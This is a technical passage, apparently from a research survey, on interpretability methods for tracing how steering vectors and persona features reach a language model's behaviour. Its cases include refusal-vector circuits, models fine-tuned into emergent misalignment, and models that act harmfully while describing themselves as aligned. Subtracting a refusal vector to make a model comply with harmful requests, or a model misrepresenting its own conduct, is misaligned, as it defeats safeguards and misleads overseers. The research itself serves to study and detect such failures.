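Some behaviours don't depend on the J-space even when they use the same information. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model passages that never named the language they were written in, such as Spanish, and swapped the vector for that language with the vector for another, such as French. When asked which language the passage was in, the model answered French. Its answer to a request for a famous author in that language changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. Answers to both kinds of question followed the swap on nearly every trial across eight passages. But when the model had to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, and it still detected when a French sentence interrupted the text.

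A similar split appeared in a task involving line length. When the model had to continue a passage and break the line at the right place, changing a count in the forties to one in the sixties had no effect. When it had to state the length, the same change moved its answer from 46 to 65.

These experiments show that a model can use one route to produce a property of its text and another to describe it. A persona's tone could likewise depend on dedicated circuits while its stated goals depend on a representation that many circuits can read. That would be consistent with the results of Weckauff and colleagues, in which some models gave harmful answers but described themselves as aligned. However, Gurnee and colleagues swapped languages and numbers, not characters, and the split in the misaligned models could have a different cause.

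Disabling the J-space more broadly produces the same pattern. According to Anthropic's summary for general readers, Claude could still hold a normal conversation but lost its more complex reasoning abilities. An experiment that steers a persona and grades only its style might therefore miss the part of the persona's effect that depends on the J-space.

The method can also miss concepts that matter for characters. Each vector corresponds to a single token, but many concepts take several words to express, so "preschool student" would show up only through related words such as "child", if at all. Because the vectors come from effects on future words, the method favours representations that the model can put into words and may miss persona features that shape the text in other ways.

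Some of the J-space's contents concern the character the model is playing. Gurnee and colleagues found "panic" and "leverage" there in safety tests when the output mentioned neither. After post-training, the J-space marked the model's replies as fictional when the model played a character other than Claude. In a model that developers had trained to write malicious code, "secretly" and "trick" appeared. These readings show that the information is present, but a concept can appear in the J-space without affecting the related behaviour, as in the continuation of the Spanish passage.

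Gurnee and colleagues' strongest evidence that conduct and self-description can share a representation comes from a training experiment. They trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect, but not to behave differently in the original situations. Its behaviour in those situations improved even without an interruption, and words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in the J-space. Removing these representations largely reversed the improvement.

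## Which paths carry a steering vector to the output?

A feature's connections show which later parts of a model it can affect, but not how much of its effect on a given behaviour passes through each one. To measure that, researchers replace internal values while the model runs and record how the output changes. They developed these methods on short artificial tasks, and Cheng and colleagues adapted them to follow a refusal vector through whole replies. No comparable study has followed a persona vector into several behaviours, so the refusal study is useful here mainly for its method.

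### From activation patching to path patching

Activation patching needs two inputs that differ in one respect. The researcher runs the model on one input, replaces a component's output with its value from the other, and measures how much the answer changes. For example, GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Suppose the researcher replaces an attention head's output with its value from a similar sentence with three unrelated names. If the model no longer ranks "Mary" above "John", the head was carrying information that the task requires.

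The shift doesn't show whether the head wrote to the output directly or influenced a later head that did. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced path patching to separate these possibilities. The method replaces a head's output only along its direct routes to a chosen receiver. These routes can pass through MLPs but not through other attention heads. Everything after the receiver then runs as usual.

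Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They patched each head's direct route to the logits and found three late heads that attend to the correct name and copy it. They then patched the routes into those heads' queries and found four earlier heads that direct the late heads' attention away from the repeated name. Repeating the procedure gave a circuit of 26 heads in seven classes. When they knocked out the name-copying heads, however, backup heads that do not normally copy the name took over, so a knockout can expose a route that the intact model does not use.

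*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) applied the same backward tracing to more than one task. According to Li and Subramani, it found that the circuit for this name task in GPT-2 Medium shared 78% of its attention heads with the circuit for a task about coloured objects. A persona study would need to compare behaviours in the same way and control for heads that are used in almost any task.

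Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of routes. Consider a model with two blocks, $f_0$ and $f_1$, each of which adds its output to the residual stream. If $x$ is the stream that enters the first block, the final stream is

$$y = f_1\big(f_0(x) + x\big) + f_0(x) + x$$

The input $x$ appears four times, once for each route to the output: through both blocks, through $f_1$ alone, through $f_0$ alone, and straight to the end. Suppose that $x$ contains a steering vector and $x^*$ is the same stream without it. To test the route through both blocks, the researcher replaces only the copy of $x$ on that route:

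$$y' = f_1\big(f_0(x^*) + x\big) + f_0(x) + x$$

If $y'$ is almost the same as $y$, the vector does not need that route. To grade a proposed circuit, the researcher replaces the input on every route outside it at once and compares the resulting change with the change from replacing the input everywhere:

$$\text{proportion explained} = 1 - \frac{\text{average change with the outside routes replaced}}{\text{average change with all routes replaced}}$$

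Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used this measure on a standard account of how a two-layer model repeats text it has seen before. The three parts of the account explained 64%, 49% and 53% of the behaviour separately, but only 28% together. Adding plausible routes raised the combined figure to 49%. Since a reasonable and widely accepted account left more than half of the behaviour unexplained, a persona circuit that merely looks right in a diagram deserves the same kind of test.

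Testing routes one at a time is impractical in a larger model because each additional block doubles the number of routes. Cheng and colleagues steer Gemma 2 2B at a point followed by 11 more layers. Each layer has two blocks, attention and an MLP, so there are $2^{22}$ routes, or about 4 million.

### Scoring every connection at once

Researchers therefore usually score edges and assemble circuits from the highest-scoring ones. Scoring each edge by patching it separately takes many runs, since even GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges. Edge attribution patching estimates all the scores together. For each edge, it multiplies the change in what the edge carries by the gradient of the output measure with respect to the receiving component's input. This gradient is how quickly the measure responds to a small change in that input.

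The estimate can be poor. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared such scores with real patching and found a weak relationship ($R^2 = 0.27$). One cause is that a gradient describes only the effect of small changes around one state. If a component has already reached its maximum response, its gradient is zero even though a large change in its input would affect the output.

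Hanna and colleagues addressed this by averaging the gradient over several states between the two runs, a technique called integrated gradients. Their method, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), becomes the following in Cheng and colleagues' adaptation to steering:

$$\text{score}(u,v) = (u - u^*)^{\top}\, \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} \frac{\partial\, m\big(h + \tfrac{i}{T}\,\alpha s\big)}{\partial v}$$

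Here $u$ is the sender's output with steering, $u^*$ is its output without steering, $m$ is the output measure, $v$ is the receiver's input, $h$ is the unsteered residual stream at the steering layer, and $\alpha s$ is the steering vector at full strength. The method increases the vector's strength in $T$ steps and averages the receiver's gradient over them. Cheng and colleagues used $T = 10$.

For example, suppose an edge from a head to an MLP carries 4.0 with steering and 1.0 without, and the gradients at five evenly spaced steering strengths are 0, 0.4, 0.6, 0.2 and 0. The average gradient is 0.24, so the edge scores $3.0 \times 0.24 = 0.72$ logits. The simpler method would use only the last gradient and score the edge zero, although the MLP responds strongly in the middle of the range. In a real model, the sender's output and the gradient are vectors, so the researchers take their dot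 product and sum it over the tokens.

In Hanna and colleagues' tests on six tasks in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG scores correlated above 0.8 with scores from real patching, and the simpler scores always did worse. But on the Mary and John task, circuits from both approximations levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits from real patching soon exceeded 0.8. Researchers therefore still have to test any circuit they find with these scores.

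### From one word to a whole reply

Classical patching compares two prompts that each have a one-word answer. Steering leaves the prompt unchanged and affects many words, so Cheng and colleagues treat the steered and unsteered states of the model as the pair. They generate a steered reply, feed the same text to the model with and without the vector, and treat each position in the reply as a separate test. The output measure at each position is

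$$m = \text{logit}(y) - \text{logit}(y^*)$$

where $y$ is the next token that the steered model prefers and $y^*$ the one that the unsteered model prefers. They discard positions where the two agree, because steering has not changed the choice there. In Gemma 2 2B, this left about 40,000 of 154,000 positions. They then average each edge's score over positions and replies, and repeat the process on unsteered replies.

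Both runs receive the same text, so any difference between them comes from the vector and not from the model's own earlier sentences. The method therefore leaves out any effect the vector has through text already written. For example, if a malicious persona opens with a threat that makes the next sentence worse, the threat's influence is present in both runs and cancels out.

Cheng and colleagues measure a circuit's faithfulness by steering the model while resetting every edge outside the circuit to its unsteered value. They accept a circuit if its faithfulness reaches 85%.

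### Three vectors, one refusal circuit

The refusal vector is the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and on harmless requests. Adding it makes the model refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it makes the model comply with harmful ones. Cheng and colleagues counted only edges after the steering point, because the vector cannot affect anything earlier.

| Model | Edges after the steering point | Edges that recover 85% of the effect | Share |
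|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 8,790 | 900 | 10% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 124,441 | 13,500 | 11% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 195,865 | 16,100 | 8% |

Passing the vector through only the remaining edges recovered almost none of the effect, so there is little evidence of a second route that could produce refusals without the circuit.

For Gemma and Llama, the researchers trained two more refusal vectors for the same layer. They trained one to make the desired replies more probable and the other on pairs of desired and undesired replies. The vectors had cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42, but their circuits shared roughly 90% or more of their edges, as a fraction of the smaller circuit. Each vector also kept most of its effect when it could act only through a circuit found with another vector. Random circuits of twice the size recovered less than 10% of the effect.

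For circuits of equal size, this is a Jaccard index of about 0.82, far above chance and well above the edge overlap of 0.05 to 0.15 that Hanna and colleagues often found between different tasks in GPT-2 small. That comparison makes the overlap between refusal circuits look somewhat more impressive than it is, because they all start at the same layer and mostly end in the same few phrases, such as "I cannot". Random edges are a weak control for the same reason. A better control would be a vector for an unrelated property, such as formal style, at the same layer, but Cheng and colleagues tested only refusal.

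Further tests suggest why such different vectors behave alike. Steering still worked nearly as well when the researchers kept only the entries with the most influence on the output and set the rest to zero, about 85% of the entries in Gemma's vectors and about 96% in Llama's. The kept entries overlapped across the three vectors more than chance would predict. Later layers therefore seem to respond to a small part of each vector and ignore much of the rest.

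Two persona vectors may therefore have a low cosine similarity and still feed the same circuit. Weckauff and colleagues found nearly perpendicular directions for harmful behaviour and self-assessment in their misaligned models. The refusal results make this weaker evidence for separate circuits, although the refusal vectors, with cosine similarities of 0.10 to 0.42, were not quite perpendicular.

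### What the heads copy

Cheng and colleagues then looked at where the highest-scoring edges end. Edges into the queries of attention heads, which help determine which positions a head attends to, make up 46 to 65% of all edges in the three models but at most 6% of the highest-scoring ones. About half of the highest-scoring edges end at MLPs, and another 16 to 32% end at the values, which determine what a head copies. In Gemma, 34 of the top 100 edges end at the unembedding. At most one of those can be the vector's direct effect on the output, since the others start from heads and MLPs that come after the vector is added.

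To check this, the researchers removed parts of the vector's influence during steering and measured how often steering still produced the intended refusal or compliance.

| Influence removed | Average loss in success rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| All changes in where heads attend | 8.83 |
| All changes in what heads copy | 64.00 |
| Only the vector's direct effect on what heads copy | 47.00 |
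| Only the vector's direct effect on MLPs | 45.17 |

The losses add up to more than 100 because the rows overlap and some of the effect depends on heads and MLPs together. The loss from fixing the attention pattern was 3 to 6 points in Gemma and 11 to 15 points in Llama.

Part of the explanation is mathematical. The researchers add the same vector $s$ at every token, so a head that reads it receives an average of identical vectors, wherever the head looks. If $A_{ij}$ is the attention that token $i$ pays to token $j$, the vector's direct contribution to the head's output is

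$$\sum_j A_{ij}\, c_j\, (s \odot \gamma)\, W_{OV} = \bar{c}_i\, (s \odot \gamma)\, W_{OV}$$

Here $W_{OV}$ is the matrix that determines what the head copies, $c_j$ is the scale that normalisation applies at token $j$, and $\gamma$ is a set of learned weights applied entry by entry ($\odot$). The attention weights affect only $\bar{c}_i$, an average of the scales. Cheng and colleagues call $(s \odot \gamma)W_{OV}$ the head's steering value vector. It has the same direction for every prompt, so anyone with the model's weights and the steering vector can calculate it without running the model.

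This also limits what we can conclude about personas from the 8.83 points. Attention could matter much more when a system prompt sets the persona, as in the preschool case, than when a researcher adds the persona at every token.

Multiplying a head's steering value vector by the unembedding gives the words that the head promotes when it copies the refusal vector. In Gemma, one head in layer 16 promoted words related to prohibition for all three vectors. For the vector trained on desired replies, a layer 22 head promoted "integrity" and "honesty", and a layer 23 head promoted the beginnings of negations such as "wouldn't" and "don't". The vector's own top words, which included "disambiguazione" and "httphttps", had no clear connection to refusal. One head in layer 17 worked against steering, and its output matched harm-related words only after the researchers reversed its sign.

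A single vector can therefore produce several different contributions within one behaviour, some of which oppose others. A malicious-persona vector might likewise produce contempt through one head and references to violence through another. But the word lists are suggestive at best. Cheng and colleagues picked the displayed words from each head's top 20, and one head's full list mixes "never" and "malignant" with "ciudad" and "jButton". The lists also show only each head's direct effect on the output, and a head may matter mainly because of how later MLPs process its contribution.

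Attention plays a larger role in some other kinds of steering. In *Don't Lose Focus*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) studied vectors added to the queries of attention heads instead of to the residual stream. Such a vector can act only by changing attention patterns. Removing the part of it that most affected attention largely stopped it from steering the model towards truthful answers. Steering the residual stream can also change attention. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) reports that steering every token strongly disrupted the attention patterns of Gemma 2 2B, while steering only the prompt disrupted them less. Large changes in attention can accompany steering without being the main cause of its effect, as the freezing experiment found for refusal.

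### One vector and several behaviours

The refusal study found that several vectors act through one circuit to affect one behaviour, refusal. It does not settle whether one persona vector acts through the same circuit for several behaviours. In the earlier example of a common trigger, three differently built vectors for illegal advice would all act through the advice circuit, so the circuits found for each vector would also be interchangeable. But hostile goals could still depend on an entirely different circuit.

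Cheng and colleagues compare refusing with complying, which is the closest their study comes to comparing two behaviours. Circuits built from only one of their four sets of replies, such as steered replies to harmful requests, were mostly about as faithful as the circuit built from all four. This suggests that refusal and compliance use much the same edges, but they are opposite outcomes of one decision, unlike tone and stated goals. Even so, when Llama's vector was cut to nine of its 3,072 entries, it kept most of its effect when steering toward one of the two behaviours and almost none toward the other. The two directions may depend on different entries, or one may need stronger steering.

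*Where is the Mind?* (2026) proposes that persona vectors are gateways, meaning that a conversation's position along the vector determines which later paths are active. It supports this with emergent misalignment and steering results, but not with measured circuit edges. If the proposal is right, steering should fail when applied after the model has selected its paths, which can be tested. That result could fit a common trigger for many circuits, but it could also fit a shared computation that only the active persona switches on.

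A researcher could test these possibilities by making a few changes to Cheng and colleagues' method. They would take one malicious-persona vector and collect replies in which it changes tone, advice and stated goals. Each behaviour would need its own measure, because a single sentence of bad advice can also be rude. At a fixed point in a fixed text, the researcher could compare a contemptuous word with a polite one, a harmful recommendation with a safe one, or a hostile aim with a benign one.

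The researcher would then have to score the edges separately for each behaviour, because averaging would favour a shared circuit. Suppose one edge scores 0.3 on all three behaviours, while another scores 0.6 on advice and zero on the other two. Their averages are 0.3 and 0.2, so a cutoff of 0.25 would keep the first edge and drop the second, even though the second matters twice as much for advice.

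After finding a circuit for each behaviour, a researcher could let the vector act only through one behaviour's circuit and measure that circuit's faithfulness on another behaviour. High values for every pair would favour one shared circuit, and values near zero would favour circuits with separate final stages. Interpreting intermediate values would require the same baselines as interpreting circuit overlap, but with an unrelated vector at the same layer instead of an unrelated task.

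Low scores would not rule out a shared early stage, so the researcher should also knock out different parts of the circuits. Li and Subramani did this by splitting each pair of task circuits into components used by both tasks and components used by only one. Removing the shared components did the most damage on every task except addition. Removing the components exclusive to one task usually harmed other tasks as much as that task, but removing those exclusive to addition eliminated 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on the others. If removing the edges exclusive to hostile goals eliminated those goals and left advice and tone largely unchanged, the goals would have their own circuit, at least in the later layers.

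The choice of units and the choice of vector could still bias such an experiment. About half of the most important edges in the refusal study end at whole MLP blocks, whose workings Cheng and colleagues did not examine closely, so the researcher would have to divide the blocks into finer units. The experiment would also trace the path of an added vector, and *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) treats as a separate question whether such a vector acts like the model's own activations.

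## Does steering use the path the model takes by itself?

Cheng and colleagues found their refusal circuits by adding a vector to the model and following its effects. The same method would show how an added malicious vector reaches the behaviour, but a model that turns malicious without steering may get there by another route. Stronger steering makes this more likely. Wang and colleagues steered GPT-4o at the highest strength that kept most answers coherent, which may be far above the strength that the toxic persona feature reaches in ordinary use. At such strengths, later components receive inputs that ordinary text never produces, and a circuit traced this way may be partly a product of the intervention.

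A recent survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), gives the usual reasoning that if intervening along a direction consistently changes a behaviour, this is evidence that the corresponding representation influences the behaviour. Such a change does show that later layers can respond to the direction, but they may respond differently, or through different components, when nobody is steering.

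### How a push can wake a silent unit

Persona vectors are usually differences between averages. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) built a tiny network in which steering with such a vector produces the right answer through a path the network doesn't take by itself. The network has four inputs and three hidden units, each of which outputs zero unless its input exceeds a threshold. The score is the sum of the three units' outputs, and a positive score means class A. Suppose class A stands for malicious replies and class B for ordinary ones, with two examples of each. The steering vector is the average malicious input minus the average ordinary input.

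| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious example 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Malicious example 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Either ordinary example | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary example 1 plus the vector | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Ordinary example 2 plus the vector | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Steering succeeds on both ordinary examples, but on the first one the whole score comes from unit 3, which is silent for every natural input. The vector subtracts half a unit from the fourth input everywhere. Only the second example uses that input, so in the first it falls below zero, which never happens naturally and switches unit 3 on. The push isn't unusually strong, since the vector is exactly as long as the natural difference between the averages. A researcher who traced the steered network would include unit 3 in the circuit for malice, although the network never uses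 it for that.

Grant and colleagues then added a context signal to the network. With the signal at 0.9, steering put the first example in an unrelated class C, although neither the signal nor the vector would have done so alone. Some behaviours that appear under persona steering could be side effects of this kind, which would make the persona look broader than it is.

In real models, Grant and colleagues examined three common interventions: adding a mean difference, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and patching a learned subspace. All three produced activations that differed from the model's natural ones by more than natural samples differ from each other. The methods may still be valid, because the unnatural part may not affect later layers. But a change that doesn't affect the final output can still alter the layers in between, which a researcher has to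 examine to count circuits.

### When later computation uses an edited value

Shih, Winnicki and Darve, in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, provide a clear case of a model using an edited value as if it had computed that value itself. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on a puzzle in which a sequence of moves changes a state, and trained it to write down the state after every move. Each state has a region, which depends only on which moves have occurred, and a phase, which takes one of two values and also depends on the order of the moves, so the model has to keep track of the phase as it goes. The puzzle has two versions with different rules for the phase, one using the quaternion group and the other the dihedral group of order eight.

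The researchers edited 16 directions of the residual stream at the token where the model had just written the current phase. This changed the model's internal representation to that of the opposite phase but left the written token the same. They checked which phase the model predicted after the next move, counting only cases in which the original and edited phases lead to different results. The prediction followed the edited phase in 80% of cases in the quaternion version and 91% in the dihedral version. When they instead edited 16 random directions, or directions perpendicular to the chosen ones, the prediction followed the edited phase in only about 2% of cases, because the model continued from the phase it had written.

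An edit could also succeed by pushing the model towards one particular answer instead of changing its state, but then the prediction would be the same whatever the next move. To rule this out, Shih and colleagues ran a move-swap control, keeping the edited phase and changing the next move to one that leads to a different result. The model's prediction changed with the move, matching the result for the actual move more often than the result for the alternative, by 57 percentage points in the quaternion version and 68 in the dihedral version.

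In another control, the researchers copied the phase representation from a real passage in which the next phase was the opposite of what the current move required. The model followed the current move in 80% of the quaternion cases and 90% of the dihedral ones, and otherwise followed the passage. The main result also held in Mistral-7B, with agreement of 93% and 94%. Models that had learned to give only the final state, without writing the intermediate ones, stayed at chance under the same edit, even though the phase was perfectly readable at the edited token. Later layers therefore don't necessarily use a value that is readable.

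The route from the edited phase to the next one differed between the versions. In the quaternion version, cutting a single attention edge in layer 22, from the current phase token to the position that predicts the next phase, removed 94% of the effect. Cutting a matched edge from the region token removed almost nothing. In the dihedral version, the same edge was still the strongest, but cutting it removed only 24%. Cutting a set of four edges, which the researchers fixed before the confirming tests, removed 69%, somewhat more than the sum of their separate effects.

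The phase was compact in both versions, since editing one or two directions was enough. A variable can occupy a single direction whether one component or several read it, so the fact that a persona feature is a single direction is not evidence that it feeds a single computation.

### When only an unnatural push works

Shih and colleagues then tested function vectors, which steer a model towards a task. To build one for translation, they give the model ten word pairs, such as "dog" and "perro", followed by a new word. They average the outputs of the attention heads that contribute most to the task, then add the result to a prompt whose examples are mismatched, so the prompt no longer demonstrates translation.

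On the state puzzle, a function vector produced the intended next phase in 64% of new cases, not far below the 80% for the direct edit. But at most 13% of the vector's energy lay in the 16 directions that hold the phase, so most of what it added lay outside them. Comparing only the outputs would not have revealed this difference between the two interventions.

They next compared function vectors with the model's natural activations on two language tasks. Qwen2.5-7B changed verbs from the present to the past tense, and Llama 3.1 8B translated from English into Spanish. Each model received 64 new prompts with mismatched examples. To measure the reference effect, they replaced the final token's activation with its value from the correct prompt, at the chosen layer and every later one. This made the models prefer the right answer on every prompt. The table shows the effects of the other interventions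 as fractions of this reference effect.

| Intervention at one layer | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Function vector at the strength that worked best | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Function vector at the size of the natural change | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| The model's own activation from the correct prompt | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Function vector for the other task, at equal length | 0.665 | −0.028 |
| Random direction, at equal length | 0.175 | −0.316 |

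The steering vectors that worked were 77 times as long as the typical natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. At the natural size they had almost no effect, and neither did transplanting the model's own activation at that one layer. In Llama, the large vector had to point in the right direction to work. In Qwen, the vector for the wrong task worked slightly better than the vector for the right one, which means that much of the effect came from adding a large vector in any of several directions.

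Another experiment tested how long the vector had to stay in the residual stream. The researchers added it at the usual layer and subtracted it at a later one. In all 14 cases, the task-specific effect disappeared unless they waited until late in the network to subtract it, around layers 22 to 24 in Qwen and 18 to 25 in Llama. The early layers had therefore not turned the vector into a lasting representation of the task. The vector also did not work simply by raising the scores of the right words, because adding it only after the final layer had almost no effect. That last result comes from a supplementary experiment that missed one of its numerical targets.

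The same experiment could help distinguish the hypotheses about personas. If a malicious vector feeds a shared computation in the middle layers, subtracting the vector just after that computation should leave cold tone, illegal advice and hostile goals in place. If all three behaviors require the vector to remain until the last layer, the case for an early shared computation is weaker.

Shih and colleagues tested one task, one layer and one token position per model, and they chose the settings because steering worked well there. After the transplant, later attention heads could still read the mismatched examples in the earlier tokens. The model's representation of the task may also be spread over several tokens and layers, in which case no single transplant would restore it. Researchers usually add persona vectors at every token of a reply, so a smaller push may be enough, and the factors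 of 77 and 26 may not apply.

### Dormant pathways

Patching can mislead even when the inserted value comes from a real run. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate the problem with a network that copies its input $x$ to its output:

$$h = (x,\, 0,\, x), \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3$$

The first hidden unit varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The second could change the output but is dormant, because it is always zero. Only the third carries the signal from input to output. If we patch the value along the direction that combines the first two units equally from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1, the hidden vector changes from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output becomes $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. Patching the third unit would produce the same output. The patch has this effect because the first unit differs between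 the runs, and changing the value along the combined direction also changes the dormant unit, which affects the output.

Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 small, on the task of completing a sentence with the right one of two names. They trained a direction in the eighth MLP layer to change the model's choice. Patching this direction removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the correct name, but patching the whole MLP layer, which includes the direction, strengthened the preference by 8%. When they kept only the part of the direction that affects the layer's output, the effect fell to 13.5%. A direction trained in the residual stream kept most of its effect after the same correction. Patching it removed 140.7% of the preference before the correction and 127.5% after, enough to reverse the preference in both cases. They argue that the residual stream is less prone to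 the problem.

The main objection in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) is that this correction also rejects genuine directions. In the toy network, the third unit carries the signal, but part of its direction cancels out in the output weights. Removing that part cuts the effect of a patch by 80%, so the output is 1.8 instead of 5. Wu and colleagues conclude that such cases are facts about the geometry of representations, not illusions. They also note that the MLP direction changed the model's actual choice in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. For persona circuits, the gap between 46.7% and −8% matters more than the dispute over the word "illusion", because it shows that part of a layer can have an effect that the whole layer doesn't have in a normal run.

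Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain how such gaps arise. When they split an activation into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching the parts approximately add up to the effect of patching the whole:

$$\text{effect of the whole} \approx \text{effect of one part} + \text{effect of the rest}$$

A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest pushes the output in the opposite direction. On this approximation, the rest of GPT-2's MLP layer would contribute about −55%. Methods that train a direction to have a large effect tend to find such parts. On one benchmark, the median score of the most popular of these methods was two to three times that of whole-state patching. Most of the excess disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the training objective, to target the effect the network itself produces.

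Trained steering vectors can also differ greatly from natural ones. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) studied models that had learned, for example, that "City 12345" is a codename for London. The natural vector, which is the activation for the real concept minus the activation for its codename, worked well in early layers. The trained vectors also worked, but they had very low cosine similarity with the natural ones, and retraining from another random start gave a different vector. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that different vectors can produce the same behaviour in general, and tests this on traits that include politeness and agreeableness. So a persona vector that works need not be the direction the model uses for the persona. Difference-of-means vectors carry less of this risk because they aren't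 trained to produce a behaviour, although choosing their strength by its effect on behaviour brings some of the risk back.

### Testing a persona feature for natural use

A first check is to push at natural strength. A researcher can give the model a system prompt that evokes the trait, project its activations onto the persona direction and compare them with those from ordinary replies:

$$\alpha_{\text{natural}} = \big(\bar{h}_{\text{persona}} - \bar{h}_{\text{ordinary}}\big) \cdot \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

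Suppose the projection averages 2 in ordinary replies and 10 in malicious ones. The natural push is then 8, which is a steering coefficient of 0.08 if the residual stream usually has a length of 100. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) already measures such projections at layer 20, along with a steered model's choices in games like the Prisoner's Dilemma. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) adds an "unsafe persona" vector from a misaligned copy of Qwen2.5-14B to the original model, so the natural push would be the difference between the two models' projections onto that vector.

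The best-known persona results do not pass this check. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Kauvar matched their steering to the natural strength, and Nadaf's injections would pass only if an effective dose matched the natural shift. If steering works at natural strength, that is good evidence that the model uses the same path by itself, though not proof, as Grant and colleagues' network shows. If it fails, the model might still use that path, because it may represent the persona at several layers at once.

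The next check is to compare the steered model with one that a prompt has put into character. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) does this for 50 behaviours, but it compares only the text, not the computation that produces it. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) suggests that a fixed vector imitates a prompt poorly. At the coherence level of prompted replies, a constant difference-of-means vector scored 29 to 35 for trait expression in three models, while the best variant of a method that mimics prompting scored 62 to 77. To compare the computations, a researcher could find a circuit by steering and then let a persona prompt act only through that circuit. If the prompt kept most of its effect, the model would also be using that circuit without steering. Kauvar's attribution graph avoids the problem by tracing a refusal that a system prompt produced without steering, but it covers only one behaviour.

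Removing the feature from a model that already shows the trait tests whether the behaviour depends on it. Removing it throughout fine-tuning shows how the trait forms, not which path the finished model uses. In the earlier experiments on GPT-4o and the open models, subtraction worked much better for some fine-tuned models than for others, and Nadaf's removal of the persona subspace from an already misaligned model left most of the misalignment in place. The persona features are therefore part of the path some models use by themselves, though often not the only path. Resetting a feature to its ordinary value is a better test than subtracting a fixed amount, because subtraction can push it below any value that occurs naturally, as happened to the fourth input in Grant and colleagues' network.

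The most demanding check is whether later layers use the feature according to its meaning. A researcher can adapt the move-swap control to personas by holding the malicious feature fixed and asking two questions that a malicious speaker would answer in opposite ways, such as whether to warn a neighbour about a gas leak and whether to keep the leak secret. If the feature only pushed the model towards "no", the model would answer "no" to both. A model that represents malice should answer "no" to the first and "yes" to the second.

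The preschool persona comes closest to passing. Under steering, the model refused only the harder square root and also claimed a child's age, although the age claim came from stronger steering than is natural. The swaps between France and China by Gurnee and colleagues are a cleaner example because they exchanged strengths the two concepts already had, but they involved facts about countries, not character traits. A malicious feature that passed the gas-leak test would be doing more than making certain words more likely in the output. The test still wouldn't show how many circuits use the feature, since both versions of the state puzzle passed the move-swap control, one through a single edge and the other through several.

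## Do differently trained misaligned models use the same parts?

A steering vector may act through a path that the model doesn't normally use. Fine-tuned misaligned models avoid this problem because they misbehave without steering. If models trained on different harmful data depend on the same directions and attention heads, training has probably produced the same mechanism each time. Most tests of this use three copies of one chat model, one fine-tuned on bad medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on reckless extreme sports advice. Because the copies start from the same weights, researchers can compare them head by head and direction by direction.

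### A direction that transfers

*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) reports that different fine-tunes converge on the same linear representation of general misalignment. The group first found evidence for this in 2025 in Qwen2.5-14B, which gave misaligned answers to 18.8% of general questions after fine-tuning on bad medical advice. They extracted a misalignment direction at each layer by comparing misaligned with aligned answers, much as others extract persona vectors. When they added this direction to the original chat model, up to 50% of its answers became misaligned.

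They then tested whether misalignment depends on the direction. In a smaller medical fine-tune, deleting it from the residual stream cut misalignment from 11.25% to 0% when they used each layer's own version of the direction, and to 1% when they used the same version at every layer. Deleting that single version from a model fine-tuned on extreme sports cut misalignment from 20.2% to 4.5%. So a direction from one fine-tune accounts for most of the misalignment in another, even though the two used different training data and changed very different numbers of weights.

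The directions are also similar. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports cosine similarities mostly above 0.8 between directions from the group's different fine-tunes. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* gives a figure of 0.90 for the same three kinds of advice, against 0.11 by chance. That persona subspace was present before any harmful training, so fine-tunes could converge because they all strengthen something the original model already had.

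### What a single adapter writes

Most of these models are products of LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a cheap form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains small matrices, called adapters, alongside them. The rank of an adapter is the number of independent directions it can write. A rank-1 adapter on the output of an MLP changes the residual stream by

$$\Delta h = (a \cdot x)\, b$$

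where $x$ is the vector of neuron activations inside the MLP, and $a$ and $b$ are learned vectors. The vector $a$ determines how strongly the adapter acts at each token, and $b$ is what it writes. The adapter is therefore a steering vector whose strength depends on the text.

The group found that one such adapter is enough to cause emergent misalignment. Its $b$ vector is almost perpendicular to the misalignment direction at the same layer (cosine similarity 0.04), even though adding either one makes the model misaligned.

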